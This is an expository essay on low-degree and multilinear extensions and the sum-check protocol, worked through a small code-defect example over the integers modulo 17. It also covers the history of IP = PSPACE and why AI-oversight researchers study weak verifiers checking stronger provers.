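# Why natural questions lack low-degree extensions

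## How a yes/no problem becomes a polynomial that a weak checker can test

A low-degree extension is a polynomial that agrees with a yes/no function wherever the function is defined and also takes values at many other inputs, where the original question has no meaning. Since 1989, complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have used such polynomials to let a weak computer check answers from a much stronger, untrusted one. The weak computer tests the polynomial at random inputs instead of going through every case.

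The usual motivation, as in MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), is a customer who stores data on an untrusted platform, asks the platform to compute something with it, and wants to know that the platform did the computation. *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Dao, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) treats the main protocol of this kind as a foundation of modern cryptographic proof systems. AI safety researchers have another use in mind, in which a person checks the work of a more capable AI system. The questions would then be about facts, right and wrong, or whether a piece of code is safe, and such questions are rarely stated as formulas. The method is easiest to learn, however, on a question that is already a formula.

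### A strong prover and a weak verifier

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier checks it. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) defines the verifier as a program that may flip coins and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The paper puts no limit on the prover, which may be any function from the messages so far to the next reply.

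The rules of the exchange must meet two conditions. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3 (completeness). If the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability above 1/3 (soundness). Repeating the exchange enough times and taking the majority outcome makes the chance of error as small as desired. The definition in course notes from Georgetown University requires a convincing proof of every true statement, but does not require a convincing refutation of a false one.

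Some claims can be proved without interaction. For example, a prover can show that some combination of conditions makes a program fail by naming the combination, which the verifier can then try. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs of this sort. Showing that no combination makes the program fail, or that exactly three do, is much harder. The obvious proof goes through every combination, and there are 2^n of them for n yes/no conditions.

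Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* tells a fable in which King Arthur orders the magician Merlin to seat the knights so that each sits in peace beside his neighbours. If such a seating existed, Merlin could present it. He sees at once that there is none, but has no short way of convincing the king.

### From a formula to a polynomial

Suppose that a team of code reviewers has agreed on an exact rule for one kind of defect. A piece of code is defective if it fails to validate its input or shares a buffer (a block of memory) with other parts of the program, and does not hold a lock, which would give it exclusive access. Let x1 be 1 if the input is unvalidated, x2 be 1 if the buffer is shared, and x3 be 1 if the code holds the lock; otherwise each is 0. The rule is then

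(x1 or x2) and not x3.

There are eight possible cases, from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). An input whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 is a Boolean point, and it represents an actual case. Three of the eight are defective: (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0).

Arithmetization turns such a formula into a polynomial gate by gate, a gate being a single "and", "or" or "not":

- "x and y" becomes xy
- "not x" becomes 1 − x
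- "x or y" becomes x + y − xy

Anyone can confirm these by putting in 0s and 1s. The rule for "or" follows from the other two, since "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)", and 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) multiplies out to x + y − xy. Applied to the defect rule, they give

p(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x3).

The polynomial p equals 1 in the three defective cases and 0 in the other five. A claim about the number of defective cases is therefore a claim about the sum of p over the eight Boolean points.

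We can also evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. For example, we can compute p(5,7,3), even though 5 is not a possible answer to "is the input unvalidated?". Such an input is called a non-Boolean point. We do the arithmetic in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Our field is the integers modulo 17, which are the numbers 0 to 16, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Thus 10 + 9 is 2, and −23 is 11, because −23 + 34 = 11. Division works because 17 is prime. For instance, 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9.

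The prime has to be larger than the largest possible count, here 8, or two different counts could leave the same remainder. Lund and colleagues check a quantity that can be as large as N! for an input of size N, so they have the prover pick a prime between N! and 2N!.

The polynomial's low degree also matters, meaning that its variables are not raised to high powers. In p, no variable is raised above the first power. A variable that occurs twice in a formula may be raised higher. For example, "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)" becomes x1x2 + x1x3 − x1²x2x3. But Babai notes that the gate rules never produce a degree greater than the length of the formula.

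### Checking a count of three

The prover now claims that there are 3 defective cases. The verifier could check this by adding up eight values if there were only three variables, but with 60 variables it would have to add up more than a billion billion.

Suppose the verifier asks the prover to split the total. The prover answers that there is 1 defective case with x1 = 0 and there are 2 with x1 = 1, which add up to 3. If the total were false, at least one of the two parts would have to be false, but the verifier would not know which. Following both parts doubles the work at every variable. Following one at random avoids this but misses most lies. If the prover lies about a single case out of eight, the verifier reaches that case one time in eight, and with 60 variables it almost never does.

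Lund and colleagues found a way to merge the two claims into one. The verifier asks for a polynomial that passes through both values, then tests it at a random third point. The sum-check protocol does this once for each variable.

In round 1 the prover sends a polynomial g1(X), which should equal the sum of p(X, x2, x3) over all Boolean values of x2 and x3. The terms with x3 = 1 are zero. When x3 = 0, the x2 = 0 term is X and the x2 = 1 term is X + 1 − X = 1, so an honest prover sends g1(X) = X + 1. The verifier computes g1(0) + g1(1) = 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim. It then draws a random number from 0 to 16, say 5, announces it, and computes g1(5) = 6. The prover must now show that, with x1 set to 5, the sum of p over the four Boolean settings of x2 and x3 is 6.

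In round 2 the prover sends the sum of p(5,Y,x3) over x3 = 0 and 1, which is g2(Y) = 5 + Y − 5Y = 5 − 4Y. The verifier checks that g2(0) + g2(1) = 5 + 1 = 6, as required. It then draws 7 and computes g2(7) = 5 − 28 = −23, which is 11 modulo 17. The claim becomes p(5,7,0) + p(5,7,1) = 11.

In round 3, the prover has no other variables to sum over and sends g3(Z) = 11(1 − Z). The verifier checks that g3(0) + g3(1) = 11 + 0 = 11. It then draws 3 and computes g3(3) = 11 × (−2) = −22, which is 12 modulo 17. The original claim now reduces to p(5,7,3) = 12.

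The verifier now uses the formula for the first time. It computes (5 + 7 − 35)(1 − 3) = (−23)(−2) = 46, which is 12 modulo 17, and accepts.

Before that calculation, the verifier used only the prover's messages and the random numbers, so it did not need the defect rule. Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* makes this observation about the original protocol, in which the verifier uses its description of the polynomial only "in the very last step". In our example, the verifier uses the description once, to evaluate the polynomial at (5,7,3). This point describes no possible code, because the values for whether an input is unvalidated, a buffer is shared and a lock is held can only be 0 or 1 in a real program. The polynomial still has a value there, since 5s and 7s can be added and multiplied just as 0s and 1s can, and the verifier's decision depends on that value.

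According to lecture slides from Georgetown University, the amount of communication grows with the number of variables times the degree, and so does the verifier's running time, apart from the one evaluation at the end. With 60 variables and degree 1, the prover sends only 60 straight lines, but its own work still grows with the number of cases, which doubles with each variable.

### What happens to a false count

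Suppose instead that the prover claims 4 defective cases. If it sends the true polynomial X + 1, the values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 and the verifier rejects at once. It has to send some other straight line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2X + 1. With the same random numbers as before, the exchange might go like this:

| Round | Claim to defend | Prover sends | Values at 0 and 1 | Random number | New claim | True value |
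|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2X + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | Y + 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 12 | 12(1 − Z) | 12 + 0 = 12 | 3 | 10 | 12 |

The prover's messages are consistent with each other, but each false claim forces another, and the last one is that p(5,7,3) = 10. The verifier computes p(5,7,3) itself, gets 12, and rejects.

The prover can still be lucky. The false line 2X + 1 and the true line X + 1 meet at X = 0. Had the verifier drawn 0 in the first round, the new claim would have been true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on and won. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance of such an accident is at most 1/17 in each round and at most 3/17 over the three rounds. (A prover that always picks a line with a meeting point succeeds with probability 1 − (16/17)³, or 16.6%, slightly under that bound.)

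The verifier must draw its number only after it receives the polynomial. A prover that knew the number would be 5 could send 11 − X, whose values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 10. These add up to 21, which is 4 modulo 17, so the check passes, and at X = 5 the line has the true value, 6. The verifier must also reject any polynomial of higher degree than the formula allows, because a polynomial of degree 16 could agree with the true line at 16 of the 17 points.

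The general fact behind this is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which Katz states in *ZK Proofs* for any number of variables. If two different polynomials have total degree at most d, they agree at a point whose coordinates are chosen at random from a field F with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in F. The total degree is the largest sum of exponents in any one term. For p it is 3, because multiplying out the brackets produces a term in x1x2x3, so the bound is again 3/17.

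The Georgetown University slides bound the protocol's error by induction. Either a lying prover gets lucky in the first round, with probability at most the degree in one variable divided by |F|, or it must defend a false claim about a polynomial with one fewer variable. Over all rounds, the error is at most the number of variables times the degree in one variable, divided by |F|. An error of 3/17 is too large for practical use, and the example uses 17 only to keep the numbers short. With a prime close to 2^61, the same protocol accepts a lie at most about once in 770 quadrillion attempts, and the numbers still fit in a 64-bit word.

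A small change to the rule shows why random non-Boolean points reveal so much more than random cases. If the case (0,0,0) also counts as defective, the polynomial becomes p + (1 − x1)(1 − x2)(1 − x3). The old and new rules disagree in one case out of eight, so a random case has a 12.5% chance of exposing the difference. The two polynomials disagree wherever no coordinate equals 1, which is at 16³ of the 17³ points, or 83%. With more variables, a single case becomes a smaller share of all cases, but a large enough field keeps the share of points where the polynomials disagree close to 100%.

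### From counting to IP = PSPACE

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently Babai, proposed interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. Lund and colleagues recall that for some years afterward, theorists generally believed that the class IP, the problems that have interactive proofs, was not much larger than NP.

According to Babai, Noam Nisan surprised a few friends on November 27, 1989, with an e-mail announcing an interactive proof for the permanent. The permanent is a function of a matrix, defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, and it is much harder to compute. Nisan's proof needed several provers that could not communicate with each other, and Lance Fortnow kept asking whether one would be enough. By December 11, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan had a protocol with a single prover, which they announced by e-mail two days later.

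Their protocol uses matrices instead of the formula in the example above. The prover states the permanent of a large matrix and then the permanents of smaller ones. Whenever the verifier has two values to check, it draws the line through the two matrices and moves to a random point on that line. This continues until the verifier reaches a matrix with a single entry, which it can read for itself. A version that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula followed quickly, and Lund and colleagues credit it to Babai and Fortnow and to Adi Shamir.

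PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) proves that, with randomness and interaction, a polynomial-time verifier can check exactly these problems. Theorists already knew that interactive proofs could not go beyond PSPACE, but hardly anyone had expected them to cover all of it.

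The new difficulty was formulas like "for every x1 there is an x2 such that...", which describe all of PSPACE. "There is" becomes a sum over the values 0 and 1, as in the counting protocol, and "for every" becomes a product. Each product doubles the degree. After 60 of them the degree could exceed a billion billion, the prover could no longer write the polynomials down in any reasonable time, and the bound on lucky accidents would be useless unless the field were larger still. Shamir avoided this by renaming variables so that none of them passes through more than two "for every" steps. The degree then stays roughly proportional to the length of the formula, and the rest of the sum-check argument works with small changes. A. Shen later found another way to limit the degree.

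### Why AI oversight researchers took an interest

If AI systems come to do work that nobody can check directly, people will need a verifier that can judge a far more powerful prover. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compared this problem to ones in complexity theory by replacing the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program. A judge who answers questions unaided can settle the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. A judge who checks a solution that an AI has found can settle those in NP. If two AI systems debate in front of the judge and both play as well as possible, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The paper calls these results analogies because no practical training method will produce systems that solve all of PSPACE.

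One of their examples, counting the primes below some very large number, contrasts with the sum-check protocol. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and the opponent says which. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge never needs a random non-Boolean point, because the opponent knows the true counts and can identify a false half at each step. A verifier with only one prover has no opponent to do this, so it needs the polynomial instead.

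Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the more practical example of an AI system that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read an entire contract to produce one piece of training feedback would be far too expensive. They cite IP = PSPACE as a leading example of what a limited verifier can do, then develop protocols with two competing provers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, return to a single prover, the AI model, with a human as the verifier. They argue that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth, and that these assumptions may not hold. Both groups point out that the classical theorems cover only computations with an exact mathematical definition, like the defect rule above, and that human judgement has no such definition.

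## Every yes/no question has an extension, but computing it takes all the answers

Any yes/no question with a finite list of cases and an answer for each case has a low-degree extension, even if nobody can define the question mathematically, so it is not literally true that natural questions lack them. Chen and colleagues note that a standard construction turns any database of 0s and 1s into a low-degree polynomial. The usual difficulty is computing the polynomial's value at the random point the verifier draws.

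### Building the polynomial from a table

Suppose that the code reviewers in the defect example never agreed on a rule. They looked at each of the eight cases b and recorded a verdict A(b), which is 1 for "defective" and 0 for "not defective". Arithmetization cannot start, because there is no formula and so there are no gates. But the table alone determines this polynomial, the multilinear extension:

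Ã(z) = Σ A(b) × Π (bᵢzᵢ + (1 − bᵢ)(1 − zᵢ))

The sum runs over all Boolean points b, and the product runs over the coordinates i. The product is the weight given to the answer at b when the extension is evaluated at z. Each coordinate contributes a factor of zᵢ if bᵢ is 1 and 1 − zᵢ if bᵢ is 0.

If z is a Boolean point, the weight is 1 for b = z. Any other b differs from z in at least one coordinate, so that coordinate's factor is 0 and the weight is 0. The sum is therefore A(z), and the polynomial matches the table at every Boolean point. Kim (2026) confirmed this with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*.

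At the point (5,7,3), which the verifier drew in the earlier example, the eight weights are:

| Case | Verdict | Weight at (5,7,3) | Weight modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | (−4)(−6)(−2) = −48 | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | 1 | (5)(−6)(−2) = 60 | 9 |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | (−4)(7)(−2) = 56 | 5 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | (5)(7)(−2) = −70 | 15 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | (−4)(−6)(3) = 72 | 4 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | (5)(−6)(3) = −90 | 12 |
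| (0,1,1) | 0 | (−4)(7)(3) = −84 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | (5)(7)(3) = 105 | 3 |

Only the three defective cases count towards the sum, which is 60 + 56 − 70 = 46, or 12 modulo 17. The formula for the defect rule gave the same value.

The two methods had to agree, because the polynomial from the defect rule is also multilinear and a complete table has only one multilinear extension. If there were two, their difference would be multilinear and equal 0 at every Boolean point. If that difference had any terms, we could pick one with the fewest variables, set those variables to 1 and set all the others to 0. Every other term would contain a variable set to 0, so the difference would equal the chosen term's coefficient, which is not 0. The difference therefore has no terms, and the two polynomials are the same.

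If we allow higher powers, there are many more extensions. For example, x1(1 − x1) is 0 whenever x1 is 0 or 1, so adding it to the defect polynomial doesn't change any verdict. But at (5,7,3) it adds −20, which changes the value modulo 17 from 12 to 9. So a prover and a verifier must agree on one extension before they start.

### Every answer counts

Suppose the reviewers change one verdict and decide that (0,0,1) is defective. The sum increases by 72, so the value at (5,7,3) changes from 12 to 16 modulo 17.

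Changing any of the other verdicts would also have changed the value, because none of the eight weights is 0 modulo 17. A weight can be 0 only if some coordinate of the point is 0 or 1. With three variables and 17 numbers, 69% of points have no such coordinate. With 40 variables and a prime close to 2^61, only about one point in 29 quadrillion has one. At a point without one, someone who knows every verdict but one is left with two possible values, so exact evaluation needs every verdict unless they have a formula or some other knowledge of the question.

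If even a few of the answers are wrong, the computed value of the extension can't be treated as approximately right, because a finite field has no useful notion of closeness. For example, 16 is no better an approximation to 12 than 3 is. This sensitivity to individual answers also lets a verifier catch a lie about a single case.

Collecting all the answers soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. Three yes/no features give 8 cases. Twenty give about a million, which a large project could perhaps judge. Forty give about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 35,000 years to judge at one per second.

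The arithmetic is easy compared with getting the answers. *A Note on Efficient Computation of the Multilinear Extension* (Rothblum, 2024) shows how to compute one value of the extension for m variables with 2^(m+1) multiplications and 2^m additions, while storing only a few numbers per variable. Given all the answers for 40 variables, a computer that does a billion operations per second would finish in under an hour.

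We can also calculate the value one coordinate at a time, using an identity that Kim states. Setting x1 to 5 replaces each pair of verdicts that differ only in x1 with −4 times the verdict for x1 = 0 plus 5 times the verdict for x1 = 1. This turns the eight verdicts into the four numbers 5, 1, 0 and 0. Setting x2 to 7 reduces these to −23 and 0, and setting x3 to 3 gives 46. The honest prover's claims in the earlier exchange came from the same numbers, since 5 + 1 = 6 and −23 is 11 modulo 17. The prover must read the whole table to make its first claim, and a verifier without a formula would have to do the same to check the last one.

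### What a formula provides

With the formula (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x3), the verifier can evaluate the extension using only a few additions and multiplications, without looking at the table. Evaluating a formula with 40 variables and a few hundred gates would take a few hundred steps instead of 1.1 trillion judgements.

However, the polynomial that comes from a formula is usually not the multilinear one. This matters because, as Juma, Rackoff and colleagues (2007) explain in *The Black-Box Query Complexity of Polynomial Summation*, a multilinear polynomial's average over all Boolean points equals its value at the point where every coordinate is 1/2. Modulo 17, 1/2 is 9. The defect polynomial at (9,9,9) is (−63)(−8) = 504, which is 11 modulo 17. Multiplying by 8, the number of cases, gives 88, which is 3 modulo 17, the correct number of defective cases, found with one evaluation and no prover.

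The earlier formula "(x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3)" is also true in three of the eight cases, but its polynomial, x1x2 + x1x3 − x1²x2x3, is not multilinear because it contains x1². The same calculation gives 12 instead of 3. Replacing x1² with x1 would fix this small example, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. For a long formula, the only general way to make the replacement is to multiply out the brackets, which can double the number of terms again and again.

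Juma and colleagues observe that if the gate rules always produced a multilinear polynomial, counting the inputs that satisfy a formula would be easy. Computer scientists believe that counting them is extremely hard. A short formula therefore makes *some* low-degree extension quick to evaluate, though usually not the multilinear one. This is enough for the sum-check protocol, which works with any low-degree extension.

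### What "low degree" means

The multilinear extension of a table with 40 variables has total degree at most 40, since each variable has an exponent of at most 1 in any term. This holds for any table, even one filled in by 1.1 trillion coin tosses. "Low" is relative to the size of the field, and 40 is tiny next to 2^61. So we can't tell from the existence of a low-degree extension whether the question has any pattern.

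Some authors use "degree" in a stricter sense that does describe the question. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* (2019) defines the degree of a yes/no function as the degree of its unique multilinear polynomial with real coefficients. A degree of 3 then means that no term in the polynomial multiplies more than three features together.

A promise of low degree would greatly reduce the number of judgements needed. According to *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (2015), the values of a function of degree d at the points within d changes of a starting case determine all its other values. With 40 features, degree 3 and a starting case where every feature is absent, those points are the 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701 cases with at most three features present. Their answers determine the answers to all the remaining cases, of which there are about a trillion.

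But few yes/no questions have low degree. Suppose the answer to a question about two features is 0 when neither is present and 1 when exactly one is. The only degree-1 polynomial that fits is x1 + x2, which gives 2 when both are present, but the answer must be 0 or 1. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy proved that a yes/no function of degree d can depend on at most d × 2^(d−1) variables. If a question about 40 features has degree 3, at least 28 of them therefore have no effect on the answer.

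Fortunately, the verifier does not need a low degree in this stricter sense. Consider a light with 40 switches, any of which turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. Whether the light is on depends on whether the number of raised switches is odd. This function is called parity, and its multilinear extension is

(1 − Π (1 − 2zᵢ)) / 2.

The factor 1 − 2z equals 1 when z is 0 and −1 when z is 1, so the product is −1 exactly when an odd number of switches are up, and the whole expression, (1 − product)/2, is then 1. Multiplying out the product gives a term with all 40 variables, so the degree is 40, the highest a multilinear polynomial in 40 variables can have. Yet evaluating the expression at any point takes only about 120 steps. With three switches, at the point (5, 7, 3), the product is (−9)(−13)(−5) = −585, and the expression equals 586/2 = 293, or 4 modulo 17.

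Parity is also as far from smooth as a function can be, because flipping any one bit of the input changes the answer. So the method does not require similar inputs to have similar answers.

It is also not enough for similar cases to *usually* have the same answer. Suppose a rule gives "no" for all of the 1.1 trillion cases except a billion chosen at random. Two cases that differ in one feature have the same answer about 99.8% of the time, but any description of the rule needs more than ten billion bits.

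Smoothness does help if it holds in every case. *On the resolution of the sensitivity conjecture* discusses Hao Huang's 2019 proof that if each case has at most s features that would flip the answer when changed alone, the function's degree in the strict sense is at most s². With s = 2 and 40 features, the degree is at most 4, so about 102,000 answers would determine the whole table. The verifier needs a short formula. Smoothness in every case is one way for a question to have one, and parity shows that there are others.

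### Why one scale is not enough

A case has to be a point with many coordinates. If we numbered the cases 0, 1, 2 and so on instead, a polynomial in one variable could still give the right answer at each number, but its degree would be enormous.

A non-constant polynomial p of degree d in one variable takes any value c at most d times, because p − c has at most d roots. In the defect example, five of the eight verdicts are "no", so a one-variable polynomial that fits them must have degree at least 5. With 1.1 trillion cases, one of the two answers occurs at least 550 billion times, so the degree is at least 550 billion unless all the answers are the same.

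In a field of about 2^61 elements, even polynomials of this degree would rarely agree by accident. But the prover would have to send hundreds of billions of coefficients, and the verifier would have to read them all. The multilinear extension of the same table, with 40 yes/no coordinates, requires only 40 straight lines.

The coordinates can have more than two values. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) gives the general definition, in which each coordinate comes from a set H and the extension has degree at most |H| − 1 in each variable, where |H| is the size of H. Twelve features with ten levels each give a trillion cases, and their extension has degree at most 9 in each variable. A single score from one to a trillion also gives a trillion cases, but its extension can have a degree of nearly a trillion.

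### Impossible and unanswered cases

All of this assumes a complete table, but some combinations of features may never arise. If only shared buffers have locks, for example, code cannot hold the lock (x3 = 1) unless the buffer is shared (x2 = 1). No possible code then matches (0,0,1) or (1,0,1), so the reviewers have no verdict on either.

The formula for the extension still needs a number for each of them, u and v. The value at (5,7,3) is then 46 + 72u − 90v. Setting u and v to 0 or 1 gives four possible values modulo 17: 12, 16, 7 and 11. But each can be any of the 17 numbers in the field, because no actual case depends on them. This gives 289 multilinear polynomials that all agree with the reviewers about every possible piece of code. In general, each missing answer leaves one free parameter.

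The usual remedy is to choose the missing values by convention. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* fills out a table that is too short with 0s. Setting impossible cases to 0 does no harm and keeps them out of the count of defective cases. If the table is large, the convention also needs a short formula, since nobody can list a trillion impossible combinations. Here we can multiply any extension by 1 − x3(1 − x2), which is 0 when the code holds a lock on an unshared buffer and 1 in every other case.

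Unanswered cases are more troublesome. If a piece of code can exist but the reviewers cannot say whether it is defective, entering 0 records a verdict they did not give. Entering 0 makes the polynomial unique again, and a verifier can check a count against it, but the count then depends partly on that choice.

### What an extension reveals about the answers

So far the difficulty has been computing a value of the extension from the answers. Aaronson and Wigderson proved that even someone who already had a machine that could evaluate an extension at any point could not, in general, use it to avoid looking at individual cases.

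They construct polynomials that a questioner cannot tell apart. Suppose the questioner has asked for the values at t points. They first look for a multilinear polynomial m that is 0 at all those points. A multilinear polynomial in n variables is determined by its values at the 2^n Boolean points, and requiring m to be 0 at a given point imposes one linear equation on these values. With t equations, we can set at least 2^n − t of the values to 1 and use the rest to solve the equations.

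At the remaining Boolean points, m may have values other than 0 and 1, so we choose a Boolean point w where m is 1 and multiply m by the weight for w, the polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other Boolean point. The product has degree at most 2 in each variable. It is 1 at w and 0 at every other Boolean point and every point the questioner asked about. Adding it to an extension changes a "no" at w to a "yes", and subtracting it changes a "yes" to a "no", without changing any reply the questioner received. By combining such polynomials, Aaronson and Wigderson show that after t questions the answers at all but at most t Boolean points can still be anything.

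The defect example is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose that the questioner has asked for the value at (5,7,3) and received 12. Let

m = 1 − 6(1 − x1)(1 − x2)(1 − x3).

At (5,7,3), m is 1 + 288 = 289 = 17², which is 0 modulo 17. At every Boolean point other than (0,0,0), m is 1. We multiply m by (1 − x1)(1 − x2)x3, the weight for (0,0,1), and add the product to the defect polynomial. The new polynomial makes (0,0,1) defective, but its value at (5,7,3) is still 12. Earlier, making (0,0,1) defective changed the value to 16 because the extension had to be multilinear. If the extension may have degree 2 in each variable, a reply of 12 does not reveal whether (0,0,1) is defective.

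So it can take 2^n questions, as many as there are cases, to be certain whether any case has the answer "yes". Choosing the questions at random does not help much. If there is a single "yes" at a random place, and the extension is a random one of degree at most 2 in each variable, t questions find the "yes" with probability at most t/2^n. For 40 features, a billion questions would succeed less than 0.1% of the time.

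Juma and colleagues independently proved that computing the sum over all Boolean points also takes 2^n questions when the degree in each variable can be 2. But with a prover's help, a verifier can check the same sum by asking for just one value of the extension. The extension is useful for checking a claimed sum, but someone still has to compute it.

For multilinear extensions, one evaluation at (1/2, ..., 1/2) gives the number of "yes" answers, and so also shows whether there are any. But other questions remain hard, such as whether there is a setting of the other 39 features for which the code is defective both with and without input validation. Aaronson and Wigderson show that, up to a constant factor, answering this takes at least 2^n/(n log|F|) evaluations of a multilinear extension over a field F. With 40 features and a field of prime size close to 2^61, that is about 450 million evaluations.

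In their proof, Alice has the half of the table for validated input and Bob has the half for unvalidated input. Any value of the multilinear extension is a sum of contributions from the two halves, so Alice and Bob can compute it by exchanging one short message. If a few values were enough to answer the question, a few short messages would be too. But earlier work on communication had proved that they must exchange an amount of information proportional to the size of the table.

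Some of Aaronson and Wigderson's other results applied only to extensions with degree 2 in each variable, which left open whether multilinear extensions could avoid the same limits. In *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String*, Chen, Hu and Ren (2025) proved one of the main results for multilinear extensions too, again by studying how much two parties must communicate. At least that limit therefore does not depend on allowing squared variables.

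### Four requirements

Before a verifier can use the method on a question, the question has to meet four separate requirements.

1. There must be a complete encoding of the cases. The features have to include everything that the answer depends on. If two pieces of code have the same features and only one of them is defective, no entry in the table is right for both.
2. The answers must be determinate. Each case that can arise needs one answer, yes or no, that stays the same whoever gives it and whenever they are asked. A convention can cover the cases that cannot arise.
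3. There must be a short formula. Its length has to be manageable for the verifier, and the polynomial that it produces must have low degree compared with the size of the field.
4. Someone must be able to evaluate that formula at random points. This can be the verifier or somebody whom the verifier trusts, but it cannot be the prover alone, because the value at the random point is what exposes a lie.

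A table of coin tosses has a complete encoding and determinate answers but no short formula. The defect rule has a very short formula, but a reviewer may follow the rule by habit without ever having put it into words. That reviewer will judge any real piece of code correctly but can't give the verifier the value it needs at (5,7,3). With three features, the verifier could ask about all eight cases and work out the value from the answers. With 40 features, it would need the formula.

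## What an answer at a non-Boolean point could mean

People answer many questions without a formula, so the reviewer might still be able to answer at a non-Boolean point if the question means something there, as it does when the coordinates are between 0 and 1.

### Coordinates as probabilities

Suppose someone writes code at random, leaving the input unvalidated with probability 0.2, sharing the buffer with probability 0.5 and holding the lock with probability 0.9, each independently. The chance of getting the case (1,1,0) is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01. The same multiplication gives the weight of (1,1,0) in the multilinear extension at the point (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The other two defective cases have chances of 0.01 and 0.04, so the code is defective with probability 0.06. The defect polynomial has the same value at that point: (0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1)(1 − 0.9) = 0.06.

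The idea comes from game theory. Owen's *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972) considers games in which each group of players can earn a known amount. Owen's extension gives the average amount earned if each player joins the group independently with some probability, and he used it to help calculate how much each player in a large game should receive. Dughmi's *Submodular Functions* (2009) gives the same definition for any function of a set, so it also applies to a verdict that depends on which features are present.

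At the point (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) all eight cases are equally likely, so the value is the share of cases that are defective, which is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The earlier calculation at (9,9,9) was the same one modulo 17, where 1/2 is 9 and 3/8 is 11. Juma and colleagues prove that the value of any multilinear polynomial at the midpoint is its average over the Boolean points. They set each variable by a fair coin toss. The average of x1x2 over the tosses is 1/2 × 1/2, which is also its value at the midpoint, and the average of a sum of terms is the sum of their averages. The proof fails for x1², whose average is 1/2 but whose value at the midpoint is 1/4.

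The features have to be independent, which they rarely are in real code. Programmers hold locks because buffers are shared. In one project, half of the code might share a buffer and hold a lock while the other half does neither, and half of each group might leave its input unvalidated. Each feature is still present in half of the code, but only a quarter of the code is defective, not three eighths. If the three features always occurred together or not at all, none of the code would be defective. The Lovász extension, which Dughmi describes, averages over nested groups of features in this way. It also matches the table at every Boolean point, and its value at the midpoint of the defect example is 0.

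The question about the midpoint is therefore clear but odd, because the reviewer has to ignore how often defects occur in practice and imagine code whose features were chosen by coin toss.

### The cost of estimating a probability

Without a formula, the reviewer can estimate the answer by drawing cases at random and judging each one. Suppose there are 20 features, which give 2^20, or about a million, cases. We want to know whether none of them is defective or exactly one is. The exact value at the midpoint is 0 if none is and 1/2^20 if one is, so one exact query would tell us which.

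Sampling takes far longer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a rule that drug-safety researchers use when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. If there were n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the side effect's rate is about 3/n. To bring that limit down to 1/2^20, the reviewer must judge about 3.1 million random cases and find no defects. Judging each of the 2^20 cases once would take only a third as many judgements, because random draws often repeat a case.

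Sampling works well for less demanding questions. If about 300 random draws contain no defects, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of cases are defective, no matter how many features there are. Dughmi's survey concerns optimization, where an approximate value is often good enough, and it describes algorithms that estimate the multilinear extension from random samples.

Could a verifier also use approximate values? It could run the sum-check protocol with ordinary fractions and draw its random numbers from, say, a million evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The last question would then always be about an actual probability. The bound on lucky accidents would still hold, with the size of the field replaced by the number of values the verifier draws from.

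A lying prover can make its last false claim nearly true. Suppose it claims 4 defective cases instead of 3. In the first round it sends X + 1.5 instead of the true line X + 1. The values at 0 and 1 are 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 4, so the check passes. The new claim is too high by 1/2 whatever number the verifier draws. The prover then adds 1/4 to the true line in the next round and 1/8 in the last, so its final claim, which is about a single probability, is too high by only 1/8.

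A reviewer might notice an error of 12.5 percentage points, but the error halves with each feature, so with 20 features it is about one in a million. If the true probability is near one half, detecting an error that small by sampling takes about 4 trillion judgements, and there are only a million cases to judge. A verifier that can calculate the exact value detects the lie however small the error is. Errors in a finite field can't be small, so the prover can't avoid detection that way, but answers can't be approximate either.

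### Estimating without sampling

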